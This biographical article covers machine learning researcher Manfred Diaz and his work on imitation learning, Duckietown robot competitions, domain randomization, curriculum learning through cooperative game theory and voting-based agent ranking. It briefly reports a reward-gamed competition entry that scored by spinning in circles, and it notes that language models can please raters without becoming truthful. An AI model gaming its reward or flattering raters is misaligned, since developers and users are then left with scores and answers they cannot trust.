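# Manfred Diaz: from Duckietown robotics at Mila to the evaluation of multi-agent AI

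## From software engineering in Havana to robot learning on Duckietown, 2005–2021

Manfred Diaz is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. He first worked on small self-driving cars and simulators for training robot arms, and later used game theory and voting theory to study how people train and judge learning systems. He wrote several of his later papers with researchers at Google DeepMind.

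Diaz's first career was in software. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied computer science at the Universidad de las Ciencias Informáticas in Havana from 2005 to 2010. He worked there as a software engineer while a student and stayed on as a software architect until 2014. He then led development remotely from Quito for two companies, GoMentr and H3alth Technologies. By his own account, he spent close to ten years in software, mostly working on distributed systems.

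In September 2016 he started a master's degree at Concordia University in Montreal (unrelated to Concordia, the DeepMind software he later worked with). Thomas Fevens supervised him, and the roboticist Liam Paull co-supervised. Until January 2018 he was also a visiting researcher in Jeremy Cooperstock's Shared Reality Lab at McGill University, where he worked on navigation aids. He spent the summer of 2018 as an intern with Paull at Mila, began his doctorate under him that September, and finished it in May 2025.

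### A guide for crossing the street

His first machine learning paper, *To Veer or Not to Veer* (Diaz, Girgis and colleagues, 2017), came out of the McGill lab. Blind pedestrians tend to drift sideways while crossing a road, and the audible signals that help them are expensive and rare. Montreal had 133 of them for 1,875 intersections. Earlier camera-based aids looked for painted stripes, which many crossings lack. The paper's method copied what sighted people do instead of looking for stripes.

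That approach is imitation learning, which trains an agent's policy to reproduce an expert's choices. In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here the observation was a picture from a phone held at chest height, and the action was a direction to walk.

Diaz's master's thesis, *Interactive and Uncertainty-aware Imitation Learning* (2018), written under his full surname, Diaz Cabrera, reprints the study with its details. The data came from 215 videos of about 25 seconds each, shot at intersections in downtown Montreal. The team asked the people filming to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them, so that the data would include recoveries. Extracting two frames per second gave the team 8,125 images. Three labellers viewed the images, each divided into 12 vertical strips,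 in random order and picked the strip that held the far corner, or "unknown" if they could not tell. Mirroring every image doubled the set.

The team then retrained the last layers of four image-recognition networks, already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, to predict the strip. They tested the networks on 1,170 frames from intersections the networks had not seen, labelled by ten other people. With all 13 choices, the best network matched the labellers' choice on 52.6% of frames. Merging the strips into left, straight, right and unknown raised the best figure to 82.2%. The 52.6% figure slightly understates the system's performance, since most errors landed on a neighbouring strip and the best network missed by about one strip out of twelve on average.

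That average excludes the "unknown" frames, which are the worrying ones. Where the labellers declined to answer, the networks most often predicted a strip near the edge, in effect directing the user to turn. A person stepping into traffic needs to be told when the system has no reliable answer. The team built an Android prototype but did not test it with visually impaired users, and the thesis lists uncertainty estimates among the things still missing.

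Diaz and Roger Girgis conceived the project together. Diaz worked out the imitation-learning side, recorded the training videos and wrote the labelling tool, while Girgis trained the networks.

### Duckietown and the AI Driving Olympics

With Paull, Diaz's work moved from pedestrians to miniature cars. Duckietown is a model town in which robot cars, called Duckiebots, drive on interlocking road tiles among street signs and traffic lights. Each car has a fish-eye camera, a Raspberry Pi computer and two motors. Censi, Paull and colleagues give its price as $250 in *The AI Driving Olympics*. The specification fixes road geometry and lane colours, so laboratories in Zurich and Montreal can run the same experiment, which they could not do on real streets.

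The AI Driving Olympics turned this platform into a competition, first held in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that met that year in Montreal. Several universities and companies ran the competition together, and Diaz co-organised the 2018 and 2019 editions. He is sixth of 17 authors on the report about the first edition, *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019). The report explains that most machine learning research on robots stopped at simulation, and that nobody had a good way of telling whether skills learned there would carry over to a physical robot. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

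The simplest of the three tasks was to keep a car in the right-hand lane of a closed track. The second added obstacles, such as other vehicles. In the third, the cars could already drive themselves, and the task was to build a dispatcher that sent a fleet of simulated taxis to waiting customers. It was scored on waiting time, empty mileage and fleet size.

Entrants could start from working baseline programs. One was a conventional lane detector with a controller, one used imitation learning, and one used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Entrants developed their code at home with a simulator, packed it into a software container that runs the same way on any computer, and sent it to a server that scored it and posted the result on a public leaderboard. The organisers planned a "Robotarium" as the next stage, a Duckietown that tracks and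 scores standard cars automatically, but they did not finish it in time and ran the best entries on real Duckiebots by hand.

About 110 users sent in around 2,000 submissions, nearly all for plain lane following, so the organisers limited the live final to that task and invited the top five. Each finalist had five runs from different starting points, and only one of the 25 runs got further than three tiles. That run, 12 tiles in 23 seconds, won the competition for Wei Gao, whose program built a small map of the road ahead and steered along it. He covered 18 tiles in total. Jon Plante, who used a hand-written image filter and a lookup table for steering, covered nine. The two teams that used reinforcement learning, SAIC Moscow and JetBrains, covered seven and four.

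Each finalist had five runs and one lucky stretch decided the order, so the ranking is weak evidence about which method is better. The collapse in performance from simulation to hardware is a much firmer result, because it affected every entry. Zilly and colleagues reported that a lane follower that had worked on real Duckiebots since 2016 did poorly in their simulator, while programs that did well in the simulator failed on the cars. Competitors had too little chance to test on hardware, and the lighting at the venue differed from what they had prepared for. The organisers also had no measure of the size of the gap between simulation and hardware.

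Some of the problems were in the judging. The online evaluation used 20 episodes on a single map, too few for statistical significance. The rules changed often and late. The first version of the distance score counted speed but not progress down the lane, so one entry trained by reinforcement learning scored highly by spinning in a circle. The organisers had also published about 16 hours of driving logs for training, but knew of no competitor who used them.

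The competition still grew. According to Censi and colleagues, the first two editions drew over 4,000 submissions from more than 200 participants, and the later format had four leagues, with racing and sensor-data tasks as well as city driving and fleet management.

### Active Domain Randomization

The Duckietown simulator already included domain randomization, a standard remedy for the sim-to-real gap. This method changes the simulator's settings (friction, motor strength, lighting) after every training episode, in the hope that reality will look to the agent like one more variation. The aim is zero-shot generalization, which means performing well in situations not encountered in training, without further training. The usual version draws each setting uniformly from a fixed range. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Bhairav Mehta, Diaz and colleagues asked whether all those draws are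 equally useful. Mehta led the work and Diaz was second author.

They first studied a simulated moon lander, varying only the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20 (the default is 13). Weaker engines make landing harder. Agents trained only on engines between 8 and 11 did better across the whole range than agents trained on all of it, so uniform sampling wasted training on easy cases. They thought it also did harm, because an agent trained on a random mixture of easy and hard simulators keeps learning and unlearning habits, and two training runs with identical ranges can end in quite different policies. Randomizing more settings makes this worse, since the informative combinations become a smaller share of the space.

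In the lander the hard region was known beforehand. Usually it is not, and the method has to find it during training.

A set of samplers, 10 for the lander and 15 for the other tasks, each propose a combination of settings. The simulator builds an environment from each proposal, and the agent's current policy runs in it. The same policy also runs in a reference environment, which is simply the simulator at its default settings. A second network, the discriminator, receives short pieces of these runs, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and estimates whether they come from the reference or from an altered simulator. The sampler's reward is

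r = log D(y | τ)

where τ is the run in the altered simulator and D is the probability that the discriminator gives to its true origin y. The reward is high when the same policy behaves recognisably differently under the new settings, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign that the policy has not yet mastered them. The agent itself trains only on the altered simulators, with the ordinary reward for its task.

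The samplers improve by reinforcement learning too, using an existing technique, Stein Variational Policy Gradient. With φᵢ for the parameters of sampler i, J for its expected reward and k for a measure of similarity between two samplers, each update is

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + α ∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

The first term pulls a sampler towards regions where similar samplers have done well. The second pushes similar samplers apart, with a strength set by α, so that they do not all converge on one hard case. N is the number of samplers and ε is the step size.

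The focus of sampling shifts as the agent learns, in an order nobody programmed. On the lander, sampling stayed roughly uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then shifted to strong engines, where the policy had a weakness. By 800,000 steps the agent had solved those. Its runs there now resembled the reference runs, so the samplers earned little reward for choosing strong engines and shifted to weak ones.

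The other tests used robot arms. In one, a simulated arm pushed a puck whose friction and damping could vary. The test settings were more slippery than anything in training. The new method beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions and varied less between runs. In another, an arm with eight variable joint settings had to reach a target, and the held-out test gave it motors so weak that it could sag and fail to lift itself again. The uniformly trained policies were erratic in that test, and the actively trained ones performed better and more consistently.

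The team then tested the policies on a real arm, a Poppy Ergo Jr., without further training. For both the reaching and the pushing task, they ran five policies per method on 25 random goals each, giving 125 trials for every setting of motor torque or puck friction. The results were more modest than in simulation, and Mehta and colleagues describe the performance as "better or similar", with a consistently smaller spread. A smaller spread is useful on a machine that can break things, but two table-top tasks are limited evidence for claims about robots in general.

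In a side experiment, the range for the lander's engine went down to 6. The samplers concentrated on the weakest engines, with which landing is nearly impossible, and the agent learned degenerate behaviour. The paper fairly presents this as a benefit, because the lopsided sampling showed that the range was wrong before any expensive robot trial. But it also shows a weakness in the method. The reward does not distinguish hard settings from hopeless ones, since both make the agent behave differently from the reference, so a person still has to choose sensible limits.

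Two follow-ups to the method appeared in 2020. *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* introduced a self-supervised version, and *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to agents that train on many tasks so that they can adapt quickly to new ones. Other groups changed the criterion for a useful environment. *Quantification before Selection* (2022) points out that the 2019 method depends on having a reference environment. It describes one line of work that optimises for the worst cases and another that fits the range of settings to one known target. It aims instead for robustness to disturbances that nobody can specify in advance.

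### Letting uncertainty decide who drives

The randomization work was about what an agent should practise on, but Diaz's own research stayed with imitation learning and the problem seen in the crosswalk networks, where a learner answers when it should hand over. He developed a method to address this with Fevens and Paull in the second half of his master's thesis. They published it in 2021 as *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Sampling and Mixing for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning*, which Diaz lists as an oral presentation at the Conference on Robots and Vision. The account and figures here come from the thesis.

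Plain imitation is known to teach a learner little about correcting its errors. A good driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the recorded data contain almost no examples of returning to it. When the learner makes a small error, it ends up somewhere the expert never was and makes a bigger one. DAgger, the classic remedy, lets the learner drive part of the time during training while the expert supplies the correct action for each resulting situation. The expert's share of the driving shrinks on a fixed schedule. Diaz Cabrera objected that such a schedule ignores whether the learner is ready, which is tolerable in a video game but dangerous in a car.

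Later variants hand control back to the expert when the learner's uncertainty crosses a threshold. DropoutDAgger, one of these, measures uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how far the answers scatter. But a network can be confidently wrong, and then nobody intervenes. The thesis method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Mixing and Sampling (UPMS), weighs both parties. Each gets a coefficient

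α = 1 − tanh(U)

where U is that party's uncertainty. The coefficient is 1 at complete certainty and falls towards 0 as uncertainty grows. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of the two gives the probability that the expert or the learner acts at that moment. If both are equally sure, each acts half the time. If both are hopelessly unsure the formula breaks down to zero over zero, and the designer must decide what the car does. Uncertainty governs exploration as well: the system tries out unfamiliar actions only when the learner is confident.

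For the learner, U was computed from 16 passes through the network with half of its units dropped at random. The human's uncertainty is harder to measure, so the thesis uses a crude stand-in that is zero while the person is giving input and infinite otherwise. If the person lets go of the controls, the formula leaves the learner in charge, however uncertain the learner is. The scheme's safety therefore depends on an expert who is always paying attention, an assumption the thesis states openly.

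The experiment tested lane following in the Duckietown simulator with a human expert. It had ten training episodes, 5,120 steps in all, and was repeated three times. AggreVaTe, in the table below, is similar to DAgger but adds random exploratory moves. Penalties are for entering the opposite lane or driving the wrong way.

| Method | Expert queries or interventions | Penalties | Times out of bounds |
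|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 5,120 | 9.1 | 2 |
| DAgger | 2,924 | 32.9 | 1 |
| AggreVaTe | 4,440 | 252.6 | 13 |
| DropoutDAgger | 2,826 | 17.9 | 5 |
| UPMS | 994 | 10.2 | 1 |
| UPMS without exploration, learner's own actions added to the data | 1,100 | 3.5 | 0 |

The clearest result is the saving in human effort, roughly a third of what DropoutDAgger needed. The safety results are mixed. UPMS collected far fewer penalties than DAgger, but each left the course once, which is too few exits over three repetitions to distinguish them on that measure. All the figures describe the human and learner driving together during training. The thesis leaves to future work how well the learner drives alone afterwards and whether any of these results hold on a physical Duckiebot.

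Later research on when a learner should ask for help has moved away from the fixed threshold. *ASKDAGGER* (2025) adjusts the threshold during training to maintain a target set by the user, such as a minimum success rate. The learner also shows the teacher its planned action before acting, and if the teacher approves, the plan becomes a new training example without a demonstration. Because this review takes time, the method suits a robot choosing its next step better than one steering from moment to moment.

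## Doctoral research on games in machine learning, and his position since 2025

Active Domain Randomization used two learning programs at once, one to control the robot and the other to choose the simulators in which the robot practised. Much of Diaz's doctoral research was about the second task. Whoever trains an agent decides which situations it meets and what earns a reward. Diaz drew on economics to describe those decisions, because economists have long studied how to set rules and incentives for others.

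Diaz lists internships on autonomous driving at Huawei Canada in 2019 and Motional in 2021, and one on explainable AI at J.P. Morgan AI Research in London in 2022. From October 2023 to April 2024 he was a resident at Google X, where he worked on language models for supply chains. He also co-organised a seminar on multi-agent learning, starting in 2022.

Between his robotics work and his research on games, Diaz worked on two projects in 2021, both listed on his *Publications* page. In LOCO, he, Paull and Pablo Samuel Castro measured how hard an environment is to explore, using an eigenvalue of the Markov chain produced by an agent that moves at random. The eigenvalue governs how quickly the agent's position stops depending on where it started. They then built an exploration method on local estimates of the eigenvalue and tried it in small grid worlds. Braxlines, a software toolkit with Shixiang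 Shane Gu as first author, gave researchers ways to produce complex behaviour without hand-writing a reward for it.

### Generalization Games

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a distribution ρ over starting states, and a reward r(s, a). The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward

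J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only the agent chooses anything here. P, ρ and r are simply given.

*Generalization Games for Reinforcement Learning* (Diaz, Gauthier et al., 2022) recasts this model as a game against nature. Game theorists use that phrase for a decision under uncertainty, where "nature" is whatever determines the circumstances. The paper makes nature a full player whose moves set the dynamics P and the starting states ρ. Training methods that had seemed unrelated then differ only in how nature plays. For example, nature moves at random in ordinary domain randomization and learns which moves to make in Active Domain Randomization, both of which appear in Diaz's earlier work.

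That still leaves the reward function unexplained, which some methods also randomize or learn. To cover these methods, Diaz and colleagues borrowed from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. They added a third player, the principal, who can change the payoffs of both the agent and nature.

If nature gains whenever the agent fails, it will choose impossible tasks, much as the lunar-lander samplers settled on engines too weak to land with. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed using regret as the environment designer's payoff. Regret is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. An impossible task on which everyone scores 0 has a regret of 0, while a task on which the agent scores 20 and the best policy could score 100 has a regret of 80. Nature therefore gains more from tasks that are hard but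 solvable. In the terms of Generalization Games, a principal has changed nature's payoff.

In a preliminary experiment, Diaz and colleagues also tested different components of the framework. A simplified combination of the players' objectives matched the best existing methods at zero-shot generalization, and in some cases beat them, with only slightly more than a hundredth as many training samples. This would be a huge saving if it held widely, but the evidence is thin. Diaz and colleagues presented the work at two workshops of the 2022 ICLR conference, and his publication list doesn't include a longer version with further tests. The paper's classification of methods is more secure because it doesn't depend on the experiment.

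### Training experiences as players

The next paper also studied training controlled by a second party, but focused on the material that party has to work with. In teacher-student curriculum learning, a teacher algorithm decides what a learner algorithm practises next. In *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024) investigated when this works. Diaz was first author, and his co-author Andrea Tacchetti is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

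They call anything the teacher can choose a unit of experience. It might be a class of images, a practice environment or an opponent. In each round the teacher draws a unit at random from its current probabilities, and the learner trains on it. The teacher's reward is the learner's progress,

rₖ = J(πₖ) − J(πₖ₋₁)

where J is now the learner's score on the target tasks and πₖ is its policy after round k. The teacher then adjusts its probabilities. It is typically a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, which keeps an average reward q(u) for each unit u and favours the units with high averages. A common rule makes the probability of choosing u proportional to exp(q(u)/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for the best unit.

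Cooperative game theory studies groups of players who produce something together, and asks how much of the result each player is responsible for. Diaz and colleagues matched the two subjects part by part:

| Teacher-student learning | Cooperative game |
|---|---|
| Unit of experience | Player |
| Units shown so far | Coalition |
| Learner's score on the target | Worth of the coalition |
| Change in score after another unit | Marginal contribution |
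| Teacher's average reward for a unit | Value of a player |
| Share of the teaching time | Share of the payout |

The players in this game make no choices, since "player" is only the mathematical name for something that can join a group. Any rule that gives a number to every possible group defines a cooperative game, so the match with training is fairly easy to find. It is also approximate, because a teacher may show the same unit hundreds of times while the learner keeps improving, but adding a player to a coalition it already belongs to changes nothing. The case for the approach therefore depends on whether researchers can learn something useful about training from the tools of cooperative game theory.

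The main tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Write v(C) for the worth of a coalition C, and n for the number of players. The value of player u is

φ(u) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C + u) − v(C) ]

with the sum running over all coalitions C that do not contain u. In words, let the players join one at a time, note how much the worth changes when u joins, and average over every possible order of joining.

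As an example with invented numbers, suppose a learner driver can practise on straight roads (S), on curves (C) and at parking (P) before a road test marked out of 100. The learner scores 0 with no practice, 20 after S alone, 30 after C alone, 0 after P alone, 70 after S and C, 14 after S and P, 18 after C and P, and 64 after all three. The table shows how many points each exercise adds for each order in which the exercises can be added.

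| Order of joining | S adds | C adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, P | 20 | 50 | −6 |
| S, P, C | 20 | 50 | −6 |
| C, S, P | 40 | 30 | −6 |
| C, P, S | 46 | 30 | −12 |
| P, S, C | 14 | 50 | 0 |
| P, C, S | 46 | 18 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 31 | 38 | −5 |

The three values add up to 64, the score with all three exercises. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that has this property and three others: a player who never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable players get the same value, and when two games are combined, each player's value is the sum of their values in the two games.

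Parking has a negative value in the example because it takes time away from more useful practice. The same happens in the paper's experiments, where the total training time K stays fixed however many units are in a coalition, so a new unit always displaces some practice on the others. A negative value can mean that a unit damages what the learner already knows, or only that the time was better spent on other units.

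The Shapley value assumes that a group's worth depends only on who is in it. In a curriculum, order matters too, and practising straight roads before curves may work much better than the reverse. Diaz and colleagues therefore also used a 1994 extension by Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik, which averages marginal contributions in the same way but allows every sequence of players to have a different worth. To compute the unordered values, Diaz's team mixed the units of each coalition at random during training. For the ordered values, they trained on the units one after another, giving each an equal block of time.

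### What the curriculum experiments found

The first experiments checked the method on image classification, where the right answer was largely known. Diaz and colleagues took five handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and six kinds of object from CIFAR10, choosing classes that a trained classifier tended to confuse, and treated each class as one unit. As expected, the most valuable unit for recognising a class was that class itself (images of the digit two had a Shapley value of 0.995 for recognising twos). When the target was all the classes together, the units had roughly equal values.

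They also measured how far the presence of one unit raises or lowers the value of another. The most negative pair among the digits was two and seven, at −0.007, and among the objects it was dog and cat, at −0.0164. These were also the pairs the ordinary classifier confused most. The measure gives each pair a single number, so it can't show whether a classifier mistakes twos for sevens more often than sevens for twos.

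The reinforcement learning test used three grid worlds, in which an agent had to find its way through two, four or six rooms. Practitioners generally believe that an agent should learn them in that order, but Diaz and colleagues knew of nobody who had quantified this. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and computed the ordered values. For the two-room target, only the two-room world had a positive value, 0.423. For four rooms, the two-room world had 0.041 and the four-room world 0.107. For six rooms, the four-room and six-room worlds each had 0.03. The results broadly fit the common belief, although the last values are small and come from five runs with different random seeds.

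The third setting was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. The learner played 200 rounds against a fixed opponent and received a reward only at the end: 1 if its total score was higher than its opponent's, 0 for a draw and −1 if it was lower. The five possible opponents included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move.

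Practice against tit-for-tat alone was enough for every target, even the opponent that always defects. For that target, tit-for-tat had a value of 0.34, the highest of the five. The result is surprising because many methods for training against a population of opponents give most weight to those in the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In this game, the equilibrium strategy is to always defect. Diaz and colleagues suggest that the defector may be too strong an opponent to learn from in such a hard version of the game, or that choosing opponents by how much they help the learner may sometimes be better than choosing them by equilibrium.

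The scoring rule favours the first reading. Against a constant defector, one cooperative move in 200 rounds loses the match, so a beginner who is still trying things out loses almost every time and gets little guidance. Against tit-for-tat, the learner wins if its last move is a defection and draws otherwise. Tit-for-tat therefore rewards a beginner for defecting, which a player must do in every round to draw with the constant defector.

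Diaz and colleagues then turned the values into curricula. The successful version ranked the units by their ordered values, dropped those with negative values, and divided the training time among the rest in proportion to their values. Agents trained this way consistently solved the target tasks in both the grid worlds and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Curricula based on the unordered Shapley values mostly failed.

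The bandit teacher failed as well. Some of its runs against the Prisoner's Dilemma opponents succeeded and others collapsed, and it had similar trouble in the grid worlds. Diaz and colleagues attribute this to interference between units. A bandit has to keep trying every unit to find out which ones help, and a learner may not recover what it forgets during a harmful one. The measured interactions fit this explanation, since they were more negative when units were mixed at random than when they came in blocks. But Diaz and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to later work, and they tested only one bandit algorithm, Exp3S, with default settings, so another algorithm or better tuning might work.

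The comparison with the bandit also favors the value-based curriculum, because its values come from training runs on every possible sequence of units, and the bandit has no access to these runs. Five opponents can form 31 groups but 325 sequences, and ten can form nearly ten million sequences. Diaz and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to study curricula, not as a replacement for bandit teachers. Its success shows that these tasks had good curricula that the bandit did not find.

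### Milnor-Myerson games and the principal-agent problem

Diaz returned to the principal from Generalization Games in a 2024 paper with Paull and Joel Leibo, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Milnor-Myerson Games and The Principles of Artificial Principal-Agent Problems* defines these games as "a multiplayer interaction structure at the core of machine learning". The name refers to John Milnor, who analysed games against nature in the 1950s, and the economist Roger Myerson, who generalised the principal-agent problem in 1982. The 2022 paper had already combined these two ideas.

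A principal is a party that sets the goals or payoffs of an agent acting on its behalf. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) describes a one-shot version of Myerson's model in which the principal first commits to a strategy. Nature then uses that strategy to draw a signal, from which the agent learns the principal's decision x. The agent takes the action a that maximises its own utility v(x, a), and the principal receives u(x, a). Because u and v can differ, the agent's best action by its own measure may leave the principal badly off, as with the spinning car at the first AI Driving Olympics.

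Diaz, Leibo and Paull apply the idea to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and to large language models. The principal can specify what it wants more easily for AlphaGo than for a language model. Go has a clear winner, so AlphaGo's developers could reward winning directly. Developers of language models want helpful and true answers, which no simple rule can measure. Many train their models on human ratings, or on a second model's predictions of those ratings, so a language model can raise its score by pleasing the raters without becoming more truthful.

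The analogy with economics is limited. An employer has to design a contract around interests the worker already has, whereas a developer writes the payoff and then shapes the agent by training, so the fault often lies in the payoff itself. Contract theory is less useful for that kind of mistake than for workers who hide what they know or do.

The paper appeared in August 2024 at *Finding the Frame*, a Reinforcement Learning Conference workshop for short papers on questions about the field's basic concepts.

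### The thesis and his position since 2025

On 6 May 2025 Diaz announced that he had defended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Through The Science of The Artificial*. He thanked his advisor, Paull, and the three members of his committee: Michael Dennis, who had proposed the regret payoff and helped organise the 2024 workshop; Pablo Samuel Castro, his co-author on LOCO; and Gauthier Gidel, who studies games and optimization at Mila.

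The title recalls *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in which Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued that designed things, from computers to organisations, can be studied scientifically by looking at their goals and surroundings. Diaz describes his research in a similar spirit on his homepage. He holds that AI has roots in economics, game theory, mechanism design and social choice theory, that foundational problems in machine learning mirror problems in those fields, and that these older fields offer well-grounded frameworks for shaping AI.

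He put this more strongly in a Bluesky post in February 2025, after the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan gave a talk on the connections between AI and economics. Diaz argued that the relationship goes deeper than Jordan had suggested and called it "profound, historical, and foundational". His doctoral papers support a more modest claim. The curriculum study showed that cooperative game theory can help diagnose why a training method fails, and Generalization Games put many methods into one scheme. Neither result requires the two fields to share a foundation, since a method from one field can work well in another without a common origin.

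His role since the doctorate is not publicly established. A copy of his homepage from March 2026 reported the defence but still called him a final-year PhD candidate, and a paper from December 2025 gave his affiliation as Mila. He has written several papers with researchers at Google DeepMind, and his CV names three of them, Leibo, Marc Lanctot and Kate Larson, as collaborators. It lists no job at Google DeepMind, and the only Google post on it is the residency at Google X.

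## Ranking AI agents with voting theory, 2024–2026

In the curriculum experiments, each agent had one target score, so agents were easy to compare. A general agent attempts many kinds of task, and its results are harder to combine. One agent may score higher in a video game while another answers more exam questions correctly, and either may have skipped some of the tests. An average needs a common scale, which game points and exam marks lack, and missing results skew it further. Marc Lanctot and Kate Larson of Google DeepMind have published on this problem with various colleagues since 2023, including Diaz on one of the main papers.

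### Tasks as voters

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, suggested treating each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents from best to worst. Diaz was not an author of the paper. The method applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine rankings or preferences into a collective decision, by using a voting rule to combine the ballots into an overall result. Only the order of the agents counts, so the tasks need no common scale.

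Its running example is a pentathlon with three agents. A finishes ahead of B in four of the five events, and C finishes ahead of each of them in three. That makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo, the most common system for comparing agents, misses C's advantage. Arpad Elo designed it for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

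P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Fitting Elo means choosing the ratings whose predictions best match the results. If every higher finish counts as a win, A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, and Elo gives them the same rating. Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. In another of the paper's examples, A beats C 90% of the time, but with ten copies of a third agent in the data, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

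An evaluator might want a voting rule to guarantee that if two separate sets of tasks agree on the best agent, merging the sets will not change the result. No deterministic rule can guarantee this and also elect every Condorcet winner, so whoever builds a leaderboard has to choose between the two. The organisers of the Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents, also had to pick a ranking method.

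### How Soft Condorcet Optimization works

Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) rates agents so that their ranking disagrees as little as possible with the evaluation data. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues introduced it in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). Diaz is the sixth of the paper's ten authors and the only one not listed at Google DeepMind in the 2024 version.

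The paper's example differs only slightly from the pentathlon. Two votes rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. The table shows how often each agent comes out ahead.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 of 10 |

C still beats both rivals 3–2. But A now beats B 5–0 instead of 4–1, and that one extra win over the weakest agent puts A first under Elo. A's fitted rating is about 53 points above C's, which corresponds to A beating C 58% of the time, but in the data A beats C only 40% of the time.

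Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. A is the right choice for someone who wants the agent most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. SCO is for people who instead want an agent that no rival beats on most tasks, which in this case is C.

Lanctot and colleagues measure how well a ranking fits the votes using the Kendall-tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The order C, A, B matches three of the votes and reverses two pairs in each of the others, for a total distance of 4. The total is 5 for Elo's order, A, C, B, and 6 for A, B, C. The Kemeny-Young method chooses the ranking with the lowest total, here C, A, B.

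A statistical argument also supports this choice. If there is one true ranking and each task produces a noisy version of it, with larger errors exponentially less likely, the Kemeny-Young ranking is the most probable true ranking. The argument is weaker if the tasks disagree because they measure different abilities, since a single true ranking may not exist.

The practical difficulty is the number of possible rankings. Ten agents have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two billion billion. SCO avoids searching through them by giving each agent a numerical rating θ and replacing the count of reversed pairs with a smooth function,

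L(θ) = Σ σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sum covers every vote and every pair in which that vote places a above b. If a's rating is far above b's, the term is close to 0. If a's rating is far below b's, the term is close to 1, the same as one reversed pair. The temperature τ sets how sharply the term changes between 0 and 1, and as τ shrinks, L approaches the total Kendall-tau distance.

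Because L is smooth, a computer can reduce it by gradient descent, which means repeatedly nudging the ratings in the direction that lowers the loss. When a vote places a above b, write p = σ((θ_a − θ_b)/τ). The update is

θ_a ← θ_a + (η/τ) p(1 − p)
θ_b ← θ_b − (η/τ) p(1 − p)

where η is the step size. The ratings stay within a fixed range. In the example, with a range of 0 to 10 and τ = 1, the lowest loss comes from ratings of 10 for C, about 5.8 for A and 0 for B. That loss is 4.03, very close to the 4 reversed pairs of the Kemeny-Young ranking.

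### The Condorcet guarantee and its limits

Theorem 1 of the paper establishes that if a Condorcet winner exists, no agent has a higher rating at the minimum of L. To see why, collect all the votes on one pair, the Condorcet winner c and a rival y. Apart from a constant, their contribution to the loss is

m · σ((θ_y − θ_c)/τ)

where m is the number of votes that favour c minus the number that favour y. By definition, m is positive against every rival. Raising c's rating therefore lowers every term that involves c and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. If any agent stands above c, moving c up reduces the loss, so those ratings cannot be the minimum.

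The theorem allows a tie for first place. In the example, A ties with C if the rating range is narrower than about 2.9τ, because A then gains more from its distance to B than it loses by matching C.

More seriously, the guarantee applies only at the lowest point of the loss. L is nonconvex, so it can have several low points, and gradient descent may settle in one that isn't the lowest. The team therefore also tried a Fenchel-Young loss, which is convex and avoids this problem. This method adds random noise to the ratings, sorts the agents, and adjusts the ratings until each agent's average place matches its average place in the votes. It is easier to optimize but loses the Condorcet guarantee. In the example, A's average place is 1.6 and C's is 1.8, so this version can put A first.

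### Elections, tournaments and Diplomacy

The first test used 12,680 preference profiles, or sets of rankings, from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data. For 865 of them, Lanctot and colleagues compared SCO's ranking with the exact Kemeny-Young ranking. The average share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order ranged from 0 to 0.043, so gradient descent usually came close to the best ranking despite the nonconvex loss.

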